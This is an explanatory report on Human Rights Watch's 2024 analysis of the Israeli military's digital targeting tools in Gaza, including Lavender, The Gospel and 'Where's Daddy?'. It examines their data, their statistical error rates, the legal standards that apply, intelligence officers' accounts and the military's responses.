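# Human Rights Watch's 2024 analysis of the Israeli military's digital targeting tools in Gaza

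## What Human Rights Watch published in September 2024

On 10 September 2024 Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates human rights abuses, published an analysis of four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in the Gaza Strip. The war there began after Palestinian armed groups led by Hamas attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. One of the tools tracks mobile phones to estimate how many people remain in an area. Another, Lavender, scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and The Gospel lists buildings to attack. "Where's Daddy?" alerts operators when a person marked as a target reaches a particular place. Human Rights Watch concluded that the tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. It warned that Israeli forces risk violating international humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, by using the tools.

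The organisation released two texts that day. A news release, Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024), summarised the findings and added demands. The longer text, "Questions and Answers: Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza" (the Q&A), has 14 questions. The first gives an overview. It is followed by three questions on the phone-based evacuation tool, three on Lavender, one on The Gospel, and two on "Where's Daddy?" and phone tracking. The last four cover the general weaknesses of such software and the law.

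According to Human Rights Watch's web page *Who We Are*, the organisation began in 1978 as Helsinki Watch, which investigated abuses in countries that had signed the Helsinki Accords, mostly those behind the Iron Curtain. It now has about 500 staff and refuses government funding. It investigates abuses, publishes its findings, and then presses governments and armed groups to change their conduct. It cannot compel a military to hand over records, which limited what it could establish about the Israeli military's digital targeting tools.

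### The four tools

On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. The evacuation monitor estimates how many have left, using phone locations and other surveillance data. It works out each phone's rough location from the cell towers the phone can connect to (cell tower triangulation). The estimates appear on a live map that divides Gaza into 620 blocks, coloured by the share of residents who have left. Journalists saw the map in a military operations room in Beersheba. Stars and Stripes (2023), the American military newspaper, described green zones that up to 75 percent of residents had fled and blue zones in the south where up to three times the normal population was sheltering. Officers told reporters that the map helped them decide how forces could operate in an area and which weapons they could use.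 Human Rights Watch warns that a commander could take a block to be nearly empty when it is not.

Lavender uses surveillance data about Gaza's residents to give each person a numerical score for suspected membership of an armed group. It relies on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data without explicit instructions about what to look for. It probably learns from data on people the military already suspects, then searches the wider population for others like them. Officers reportedly set the score above which they can mark a person as a target.

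The Gospel is roughly the equivalent of Lavender for structures. Its algorithm processes surveillance data and produces lists of targets for military planners. Media reports describe four categories: military targets, underground targets such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are large civilian structures that the military reportedly attacks in the hope that shocked civilians will put pressure on Hamas. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that less is known about how The Gospel works than about how Lavender works.

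The military uses "Where's Daddy?" after someone has marked a person as a target. The tool tracks the location of that person's phone and notifies operators when it enters a chosen place, often the family home according to media reports, so that forces can attack there. It does not reassess whether the person is a lawful target, so operators still get the alert if the person was marked by mistake. The alert can also be wrong because people in a war zone change phones and numbers, and somebody else may have the phone.

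### The rules the tools have to meet

Human Rights Watch assessed the tools against long-standing laws of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes these laws, explains the basic rules in *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017). These rules appear in a treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and are also customary law, which binds states through general practice.

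Under the rule of distinction, attackers must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

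Feasible precautions are the practicable steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) formulates the customary rule as requiring "constant care" in all military operations and every feasible precaution to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. The attacker's duty to do "everything feasible to verify" that a target is a military objective, in the ICRC's words, matters especially for software that proposes targets.

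Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test is based on what the attacker could reasonably expect before the strike.

If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, attackers must presume that they are, according to *Civilian person*, an entry in the ICRC's online casebook. In practice, someone has to assess whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack", according to a later ICRC paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Additional Protocol I extends the presumption of civilian status to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes.

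In the Q&A, Human Rights Watch treated distinction and precautions as the two most pertinent rules for Lavender and The Gospel. It also argued that Lavender conflicts with the presumption of civilian status, because scoring a whole population for suspicion creates the opposite presumption. It discussed proportionality mainly in relation to "Where's Daddy?". The law does not forbid attacking a military commander at home, but the attacker must still weigh the harm to everyone else there, and Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the Israeli military was doing so.

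### Why these are not autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch called the Israeli tools "data processing systems that provide information to Israeli military planners". The usual term for such software is decision-support system, though the Q&A does not use it. Human Rights Watch did not class the tools as autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets from sensor data without further human input, because a human decides whether to attack a recommended target and carries out the attack separately. The ICRC makes the same distinction and leaves tools that aid human decisions outside its analysis of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch has long campaigned for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and classing the Israeli tools among them would have suited that campaign.

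Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ most clearly in what happens after an error. If the software wrongly identifies a civilian as a fighter (a false positive), an autonomous weapon will attack that civilian unless something stops it. With a decision-support system, a person must first accept the false identification and then act on it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) call the first risk direct and the second indirect. They give "Where's Daddy?" as an example of decision support during mission execution.

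They also warn that the same machine can either support a person's decision or act without one. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Decision support can become similarly automatic in practice without any change in the software. If people trust a machine's output too much, even against contrary evidence (automation bias), they may approve whatever appears on the screen. Human Rights Watch shared this worry, writing that each Israeli tool requires human input and oversight, but also that the tools encourage overreliance because they seem accurate and unbiased. Classifying the tools as decision support therefore means that people make the decision to attack, but doesn't establish how much checking they do.

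### The sources

Human Rights Watch drew on public statements by Israeli officials, media reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and previously unreported material that the Israeli military had published. The table has no column for the interviews because the Q&A does not link any of them to a particular tool.

| Tool | Statements by the military or its officers | Media reports | Material on military websites |
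|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation monitor | Officers' remarks to journalists | Descriptions of the operations room and map | Population and operational data left in a website's code |
| Lavender | An acknowledgement of a "database"; an officer's 2023 presentation; a 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200 | The role of officers in setting the threshold | None cited |
| The Gospel | None cited apart from the website articles | Types of target, including "power targets" | Articles from 2020 and 2023 |
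| "Where's Daddy?" | None cited | Phone tracking and alerts, often at family homes | None cited |

The evidence is stronger for some tools than for others. Officers of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, gave technical details about a system, but Human Rights Watch had to infer that they were describing Lavender or something built on the same technology. For the evacuation monitor, the data on the website resemble what journalists had described, but Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or how they were used. One of the military's own articles does mention the Gospel by name.

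"Where's Daddy?" is the hardest tool for an outside reader to judge. Human Rights Watch wrote that it "was able to confirm" that the military uses a tool with this function, but it did not explain how it confirmed this, and it could not confirm any other technical details. The rest of its description comes from press reports.

### How strong the central claim is

The two texts of 10 September state the main finding slightly differently. In the Q&A, Human Rights Watch "found" that the four tools "use faulty data and inexact approximations to inform military actions". In the news release, it found only that they "appear to rely on" such data, in ways that "could contravene" Israel's obligations. On surveillance, the Q&A is more cautious, saying that the tools "apparently" rely on systematic surveillance of Gaza's residents, while the release drops the qualifier. The release also quotes Zach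 Campbell, the organisation's senior surveillance researcher, as saying without qualification that the military uses "tools not fit for purpose". The variation looks more like loose drafting than a deliberate difference in confidence.

"Appear to rely on" fits the evidence better than the other version. Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender and acknowledged that, without it, outsiders cannot fully know which data the tool uses. It thought it "likely" that The Gospel learns in the same way as Lavender, but this is a guess based on the tools' resemblance. The argument about phone data is better supported, since cell tower triangulation is imprecise anywhere, and in Gaza the war had damaged the network and left people without electricity to charge their phones. Human Rights Watch argued that the data were too coarse for the purpose, but it did not measure how often the map was wrong.

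The Q&A also bases part of its case on the ways machine learning in general can fail: nobody can inspect how it reached a result, it reproduces the biases of the people and data behind it, and bad data lead to bad results. These are good reasons to expect mistakes from Lavender and The Gospel, but they don't establish an error rate for either.

Human Rights Watch said that the military's use of the tools risked violating the law, but it did not find that any named strike was unlawful. It wrote that it had "not been possible to document when and where" the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The use of other intelligence matters because an analyst who checks a Lavender score against independent sources, and discards it if they disagree, is using the tool very differently from one who passes the name on for attack without checking.

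The most serious legal statement in the Q&A is therefore conditional. The Q&A states that if Israeli forces act on the recommendations of Lavender or The Gospel without sufficient scrutiny or any additional information, and the resulting attacks harm civilians, the forces are violating the laws of war and may be committing war crimes. Human Rights Watch added that this kind of use "has been reported". The best-known reports rely on anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, and the military disputes their account. The news release also cites the Gaza Health Ministry's count of more than 40,000 dead, but does not attribute any share of those deaths to the tools.

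### The unanswered letter and the recommendations

Human Rights Watch sent the Israeli military a letter with detailed questions on 13 May 2024, but had received no reply by the time it published its analysis in September. The analysis therefore draws on public statements that the military and its officers had made for other purposes.

The letter and the main recommendations appear only in the news release. Human Rights Watch called for impartial investigations to determine "whether and to what extent" the tools had unlawfully contributed to the loss of civilian life and property, and what would prevent further harm. This wording is consistent with the limits stated in the Q&A, because the organisation had not been able to establish such a link itself. It also urged Israel to ensure that its military technology complies with international humanitarian law and that its use of the tools respects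 Palestinians' right to privacy.

The most specific recommendation is that the military should make no targeting decision "based solely on recommendations by a machine learning tool". The military could still use Lavender and The Gospel if other evidence also supported each decision. The recommendation sets no standard for how much other evidence is needed or how independent of the tool it must be. It also does not clearly cover the evacuation monitor or "Where's Daddy?", because Human Rights Watch describes them as phone-tracking tools, not as machine learning. Yet Human Rights Watch considers phone location too inaccurate to guide attacks.

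## What the military's own material shows about data and methods

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake. The data were in the source code of the website where the military posts evacuation information for Gaza, and any visitor could view them. The military divides Gaza into 620 blocks, and for each block the code listed population figures, civilian movements, the presence of Israeli troops, the cumulative number of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families.

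The researchers mapped the entries on troop presence to work out when the data were current. The pattern fitted mid-November 2023, when Israeli troops held most of the north but had not yet reached the southern city of Khan Younis. But the population figures matched census data from about ten years earlier.

Human Rights Watch could not confirm the data's origin or use, but thought they looked like operational data for tracking people's movements through Gaza and projecting how many civilians an attack in a given area would harm. The contents support that reading, because a website for directing residents doesn't need troop positions or a tally of attacks. The contents don't show that anyone consulted the data before a particular strike.

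The age of the population figures would matter if officers relied on them. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis of the military's civilian estimates, points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's population was born in the past decade. But intelligence officers have described starting from a list of each building's residents, so the census figures may have played no part in decisions about individual houses.

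### Counting people by counting phones

The 620 blocks are the clearest link between the website data and the map that officers showed reporters in Beersheba in October 2023. According to the press accounts that Human Rights Watch collected, that map also labeled hospitals, mosques and shelters, and the military was tracking more than a million phones. Gaza's telecommunications ministry had counted 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, so the military was tracking nearly every phone in Gaza, but there was only about one phone for every two residents.

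Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, described how officers turned phone signals into an estimate for a single building. They first estimated the number of working phones in a block from the signals that cell towers received. They then compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to get the share of residents still there. Finally, they assumed that the people in the building had left at the same rate as their neighbours:

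*people in the house = residents before the war × (phone use in the block now ÷ phone use in the block before the war)*

*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, describes the same method. According to the investigation, if the military estimated that half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, the software counted a house of ten people as a house of five. Because families tend to leave or stay together, half the houses in a neighbourhood of ten-person homes might still hold ten people and the other half none, which would make the estimate of five correct on average but wrong for every house.

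War also crowds people into the houses that remain occupied. On 16 November 2023, an Israeli strike hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was targeting a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war. Most of the neighbourhood had emptied by the time of the strike, so the formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful of people inside. Two surviving brothers told Kingsley that 52 people were inside and that at least 42 of them died.

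The phone counts are unreliable. A phone's connections to nearby towers give only a rough position, so a phone that seems to be in one neighbourhood may be in the next. Damage to the network makes this worse, because a phone that loses its nearest tower may connect to one further away. Other phones drop out of the count when their batteries die, and Israel had cut the power lines into Gaza and the territory's only power station had run out of fuel. Hours before the strike on the Malaka house, phone reception failed throughout Gaza.

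Comparing phone use with prewar levels allows for small children, who had no phones before the war either, as long as families leave together. The comparison fails when phones go silent for reasons other than people leaving. If half the residents of a block had left and half of the remaining phones had flat batteries, phone use would fall to a quarter of its old level. Officers would conclude that three quarters of the residents had left, and would count a house of ten people as 2.5. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the software did produce fractions of people.

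In December 2024 The Washington Post reported a cruder version of the calculation, described by a soldier whose unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts divided the number of people in a district, derived from phones connecting to a nearby tower, by the number estimated to live there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the system showed the building in green and the case could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier said the formula did not account for children without phones. They distort the result because this version makes no comparison with prewar phone use.

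Some estimates were more complex. The Post's sources also described software that analysed drone footage alongside phone signals, and officers told Kingsley that they sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to the people nearby, or tried to trace the phones of a building's other prewar residents. This tracing could take more than an hour, and officers pursuing thousands of low-ranking militants often lacked the time.

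A statistical estimate can be more accurate than conventional intelligence. Just Security gives the example of Allied mathematicians in the Second World War, who used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put it at 1,400, and German records later gave 245. But the mathematicians were estimating a national total, while the Israeli military was using an average to decide whether people were inside a particular house. The Allies could also check their estimate after the war. Kingsley reported that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so officers had almost no way to find out how accurate their estimates were.

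The military had reason to check the model's assessments, because from November 2023 senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that some were badly wrong, and Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more. In its statement to the Times, the military said that its methods in general complied with the law but did not address questions about the model. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha had already acknowledged to the Times in October 2023 that the phone-tracking system was "not a 100 percent perfect system", a remark +972 Magazine quotes, but he maintained that it gave officers the information they needed.

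Phone-based estimates were still in use in mid-2025. In +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty*, one intelligence source said that green now meant at most 20 percent of an area's residents remained. At 20 percent, a house of ten people was counted as holding two. The source had worked on an area of Khan Younis that was green in the tables but, the source said, clearly still had people in it.

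### Finding one person

In a count of a whole district, some location errors cancel out. If the towers place one phone a block too far east and another a block too far west, the total may still be about right. Errors from flat batteries don't cancel out, because they all lower the count. "Where's Daddy?" has a harder task because it has to place a particular person in a particular house. The phone number must belong to the target, the target must be carrying the phone, the phone must be in the house, and the target must still be there when the bomb lands.

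One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Palestinians change phones constantly in war, give them to a friend or a wife, or lose them. Another source, an officer the magazine calls B., said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had passed his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else.

A home address makes the task easier. Kingsley describes a common method in which software compared a phone's location with its owner's address and flagged the phone when the two roughly matched. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls to decide whether they had found the wanted man. The location can be coarse because the software only has to check whether the phone is near a known house. The method works less well once most of the population has left home.

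Human Rights Watch went further and argued that neither tower data nor a phone's GPS data is accurate enough on its own to guide a precision attack. This is convincing for tower data but too sweeping for GPS as a claim about where the phone is. Officers told Kingsley that hacking a handset sometimes showed them how many floors a target had climbed and which way he was facing. The other half of the argument, that a phone is a poor proxy for its owner, applies to both kinds of data, because even an exact location doesn't show who is holding the phone unless someone also listens in.

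Even a correct location can be out of date by the time of a strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left and survived, but the strike killed two women. Abraham and Szor (2026) report in *‘NAZA’*, an article about their documentary of that name, that in many cases the target turned out not to have been in the house. They based the film on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers.

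### The lecture and the book

The phone-based tools estimate people's locations, while Lavender estimates who they are. The best evidence about Lavender's method comes from two senior Unit 8200 officers who described such a tool before the war.

In February 2023 the unit's head of data science and AI gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University under the name "Colonel Yoav". Human Rights Watch quotes his description of a tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides, and the slides show a system that takes in data about existing Hamas operatives, learns their characteristics, and rates other Palestinians by how closely they resemble those operatives. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the colonel said. He also stressed that people made the final decisions.

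Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, published *The Human-Machine Team* that year under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. The book includes a short guide to building a "target machine". Sariel argued that people are a bottleneck because they cannot produce enough targets each day of a war, however many analysts an army assigns. The machine would draw on "hundreds and thousands" of features, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months, or moving house often. People would choose the features at first, and the machine would later find its own.

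The book proposes a design and doesn't mention Lavender. Still, three people familiar with the military's systems told The Washington Post that shared WhatsApp groups, frequent changes of address or phone number, and a mention in Hamas files raised a person's Lavender score. Changes of address and phone are weak signs in wartime, because moving and replacing a lost phone became ordinary once the military had ordered more than a million people out of their homes. A tool that learned from peacetime data could treat fleeing the bombing as a sign of militancy unless its developers corrected for this.

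### How positive-unlabelled learning works

According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in the lecture used positive-unlabelled learning, a kind of machine learning for cases where developers have some confirmed examples of what they seek and no confirmed examples of anything else. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak gives the same account of Lavender in Woodcock and Rehak (2026), *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. Applied to Gaza, the method would work roughly as follows:

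1. The military lists people whom it regards as confirmed members of armed groups. These are the positive examples.
2. Everyone else is unlabelled. Most are civilians, but some are fighters whom the military has not identified.
3. For each person, the developers assemble features from phone records, social connections, movements and other surveillance data.
4. An algorithm learns which combinations of features distinguish the listed people from the rest, with a correction for the fighters hidden among the rest.
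5. The tool gives everyone a score for their resemblance to the listed people. Lavender's scores reportedly run from 1 to 100.
6. Officers choose a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a possible target.

The correction in the fourth step depends on how people got onto the list. For a person with a given set of features,

*P(on the list) = P(on the list, if a fighter) × P(fighter)*

The algorithm can learn from the data how likely a person is to be on the military's list of known fighters, but the military wants to know how likely that person is to be a fighter. If every fighter had the same chance of being on the list, say one in five, the developers could divide the first probability by that chance to get the second. If the military was more likely to know about some kinds of fighter than others, this division doesn't work, and the algorithm gives high scores to people who resemble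 the fighters the military already knew about.

That was probably the situation in Gaza. B. told +972 Magazine that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, the people it now wanted Lavender to find, and didn't know who they were. The list may also have included people who were not fighters. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The tool would then learn to pick out people who communicate as rescue workers do.

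### Why a small error rate can mark many civilians

Even an accurate tool makes many mistakes when it searches a large population for a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gaza has 2.2 million people, of whom 35,000 are fighters, and that a tool correctly marks 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 percent of everyone else. It would mark 31,500 fighters and 21,650 other people, so about 41 percent of those it marked would not be fighters.

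The result depends heavily on whom the tool searches. If it searched only 550,000 adult men, again an invented figure, the same error rates would mean that about 14 percent of the people it marked were not fighters. The threshold also matters. If officers lowered it so that the tool identified 95 percent of the fighters in the whole population but wrongly marked 3 percent of everyone else, it would mark about 98,000 people, two thirds of whom would not be fighters. To match the error rate of about 10 percent that intelligence officers have reported, a tool that identifies 90 percent of fighters could wrongly mark only about 0.16 percent of other people.

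With positive-unlabelled learning, developers also can't calculate the share of mistakes from the training data alone. They can hide some confirmed fighters from the algorithm to see how many it finds, and they can count how many people it marks. But to work out how many of those marked are civilians, they need to know how many fighters there are in total. The table keeps the two measurable results fixed, at 90 percent of fighters found and 53,150 people marked, and changes only the total number of fighters.

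| Fighters in the population (invented) | Fighters marked | Other people marked | Share of marked people who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 35,150 | 66% |
| 35,000 | 31,500 | 21,650 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 8,150 | 15% |

The calculated error depends partly on whom the military counts as a fighter. If it includes police officers or civil defence workers, the error falls even though the tool marks the same people.

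### Testing Human Rights Watch's inferences

Human Rights Watch had good evidence for linking the tool described in the lecture to Lavender. Both tools learn from known militants, score other people by resemblance, and let officers set the threshold. The dates also fit, since The Washington Post reported that the military developed Lavender in 2020, a year before it first used the tool described in the lecture. But Kingsley's sources described Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the military's own description. A scoring tool could feed its results into such a database, and people might use one name for both. Human Rights Watch was right to leave open the possibility that the lecture described a different tool.

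Human Rights Watch's view that The Gospel "likely" uses positive-unlabelled learning is much weaker. The Washington Post, which published its investigation three months after the Q&A, described The Gospel as an umbrella system built on hundreds of algorithms. One algorithm in this effort searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging around buried rockets. Developers could train this kind of image recognition in the ordinary way, on pictures with and without the fabric. Some of the other algorithms may use positive-unlabelled learning, but the whole system is unlikely to rely on one method.

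The Q&A also wrongly describes the training data as "labeled (positive) and unlabeled (negative)". Unlabelled data contain both classes, and the method is designed to handle that mix. An algorithm that treated every unlisted person as a civilian would count undiscovered fighters as civilians and learn to treat their habits as signs of being a civilian. This error doesn't affect the rest of Human Rights Watch's explanation, which correctly describes a search for more suspects in the general population.

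More of Human Rights Watch's argument depends on the claim that the process "relies to a large degree on unsubstantiated guesswork". It makes this claim because many of the data points would be unconfirmed. But the method is designed to draw conclusions from unconfirmed cases, and developers can test how well it works, so "guesswork" is unfair to the technique. The word is fairer if officers treat one person's score as proof. The score measures how closely that person resembles people on a list, and does not show that they have joined an armed group or taken part in fighting.

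The stronger objection is that the military may not have had the data to measure its mistakes. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a research organisation that supports security cooperation between the United States and Israel, found that the system the military used in 2021 lacked data on what was not a target. Positive-unlabelled learning is designed for this situation, so the finding makes Human Rights Watch's account of the method more plausible. It also means the developers could not have learned from their existing data how often the system marked civilians. To find out, analysts would have had to investigate each person in a sample of those it marked.

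## What intelligence officers and the military say about how the tools are used

Lavender's scores and The Gospel's lists lead to deaths only if officers act on them. Human Rights Watch had no records of how officers used the tools and relied on press reports. Most of these reports are based on what intelligence personnel anonymously told one journalist, Yuval Abraham, who wrote for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call.

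### The Gospel and power targets

For his first investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in +972 Magazine in November 2023, Abraham interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. They said that The Gospel recommends, among other things, attacks on homes where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad live. It works fast enough to cover junior members, whose homes the military had not regularly marked in earlier wars. A former officer said that a person looks over each target before an attack but need not spend long on it. Another source, who worked in the division that prepares targets, described going through a checklist under pressure to produce as many targets as possible.

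The military itself had publicized this speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a new machine produced 100 a day. By the military's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day, compared with about 140 a day in 2021.

Power targets accounted for 1,329 of the 2,687 targets the military said it bombed in the first five days. One source recalled orders to look for high-rises where half a floor could be linked to Hamas. But the sources who described these attacks had worked on power targets in earlier wars, when the rules required the buildings to be empty. The evidence that the military now struck occupied towers comes from Palestinian witnesses and videos. Residents of the 12-storey Al-Taj building in Gaza City said a strike without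 warning on 25 October 2023 buried about 120 people. The military did not answer questions about specific attacks, but said it gave warnings when circumstances allowed, including more than 25,000 live phone calls.

Human Rights Watch listed power targets among The Gospel's outputs. Abraham's article supports this only weakly, because its four categories cover everything Israeli aircraft struck, and it links The Gospel most clearly to family homes.

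### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The six intelligence officers in the second investigation, which +972 Magazine published on 3 April 2024, had all served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. They said that in earlier wars the military had targeted only senior commanders for assassination at home. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of a man's rank, find his house and work out when he was there. After 7 October the military made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, and a list of a few dozen names grew to tens of thousands. Four of the six said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B., the senior officer among them, said this was the peak and that the number changed all the time.

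According to the sources, the military gave blanket approval to use Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Officers no longer had to ask why the software had chosen a person or look at the underlying intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could reveal that a wife was using the phone, but not that a male target was a civilian.

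Officers then entered the names into "Where's Daddy?" and similar trackers. One source said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. The sources said the military preferred to strike men at home because they were easier to find there. For junior men, it used cheaper unguided bombs that brought down the whole house. One source said officers could kill up to 20 civilians for each junior target, while another put the limit at 15. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The limits were far higher for senior commanders, and B. recalled a strike on a battalion commander in which officers expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

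The six disagree about how long this lasted. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants went on for only a week or two. Another source said that "Where's Daddy?" did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks into the war, after ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, the blanket approval came just as the campaign was ending, and far fewer people died in strikes on Lavender's targets than the figure of 37,000 suggests. The officers may have served in different units and seen different things.

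Some of the intelligence officers defended the tool. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another source defended accepting errors to save analysts' time. Their account of the brief checks is more credible because they were defending the practice.

### What the 10 percent measures

Before the blanket approval, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas and that the other 10 percent were mistakes. The chance that Lavender would mark any given civilian would be much lower than 10 percent.

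If the same share held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would be mistakes. The size of the sample alone makes this figure uncertain. With a sample of 300, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 2,400 to 5,000.

The score threshold matters more, because lowering it can raise the share of mistakes. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. To use invented numbers, if a strict threshold marked 20,000 people, 10 percent of them by mistake, and a looser one added another 17,000, 25 percent of them by mistake, there would be 6,250 mistakes among 37,000 people, or about 17 percent. None of the sources said which threshold applied when the staff drew the sample.

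The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza, is broader than membership of its armed wing. B. said that when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. A checker using the broader definition would have counted many of these as correct.

The 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths either, because the military did not attack everyone on the list, and those it attacked often died with relatives or neighbours whom Lavender had never marked. The 10 percent also may not include later mistakes, when the tracker followed a phone that had passed to someone else.

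### Israel's answers

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded to the Lavender allegations in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It denied using any AI tool that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that IDF directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

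On 18 June 2024 the IDF (2024) published a longer account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. In the updated text, the military describes The Gospel as a tool that suggests buildings and other objects for an analyst to investigate. The analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm. It says Lavender connects data about members of armed groups, and that a person's presence in it is not enough to make them a target.

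| What officers said | What the military answered | What it left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants | It is a database, and no AI system predicts who is a terrorist | What the ranking tool in the 2023 lecture was |
| It marked up to 37,000 people for attack | It is not a list of operatives eligible for attack | How many people it contains |
| About 10 percent of those marked were mistakes | The military verifies the data, and the tools reduce errors | Any error rate |
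| An officer spent about 20 seconds on a name | Directives require an independent examination | How long examinations took in practice |
| The Gospel generates targets almost automatically | It makes suggestions that people must check | How many suggestions analysts reject |
| Fixed limits allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior target | Each strike requires its own assessment | What limits officers actually worked to |
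| The military systematically bombed men in their homes | It had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people at home | How often it chose to strike at home, and the role of "Where's Daddy?" |

The military acknowledges Lavender and The Gospel by name and accepts that The Gospel proposes objects for investigation. It says that any member of an armed group is a lawful target, which fits the officers' account of a list that included junior men. In the April statement, it defended unguided bombs as standard weapons but said that most of its munitions were precision-guided.

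The military's denial that any AI system predicts who is a terrorist is the hardest to accept, because Colonel Yoav described a ranking tool in his lecture. The Conversation also reports that in 2021 an intelligence official told The Jerusalem Post that Israel had won its first "AI war". The denial could still be true in a narrow sense if the military uses "identify" only for an analyst's final decision or calls the ranking tool by another name.

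The Q&A does not discuss the June paper, although the military had published it almost three months earlier. The omission matters because the paper contains the military's fullest description of its procedures. Human Rights Watch wanted no targeting decision to be based solely on a machine learning tool, and the military says in the paper that its procedures already forbid this. The two sides agree on the rule but dispute whether officers followed it.

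In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an April 2024 analysis, the war crimes researcher Elliott reconciled the accounts by suggesting that the military describes how the tools and procedures are meant to work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. He noted that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second checks. In a published reply, Cox, a former American military lawyer, objected that Elliott had accepted unnamed sources too readily. That is a fair warning about any one detail, but the military could answer it by releasing records of how analysts checked names in October 2023.

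### The Washington Post's investigation

In December 2024 The Washington Post published an investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Much of it concerned arguments inside Unit 8200 that began years before the war. Two former senior officers described an audit which found that some software for processing Arabic could not correctly interpret important slang. For example, Hamas members used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this from references to the fruit.

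Former officers also said that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. Analysts could open the underlying data, but commanders saw only the conclusion. Commanders who did not know which findings came from an algorithm could not give them extra scrutiny, so their approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears in the military's account.

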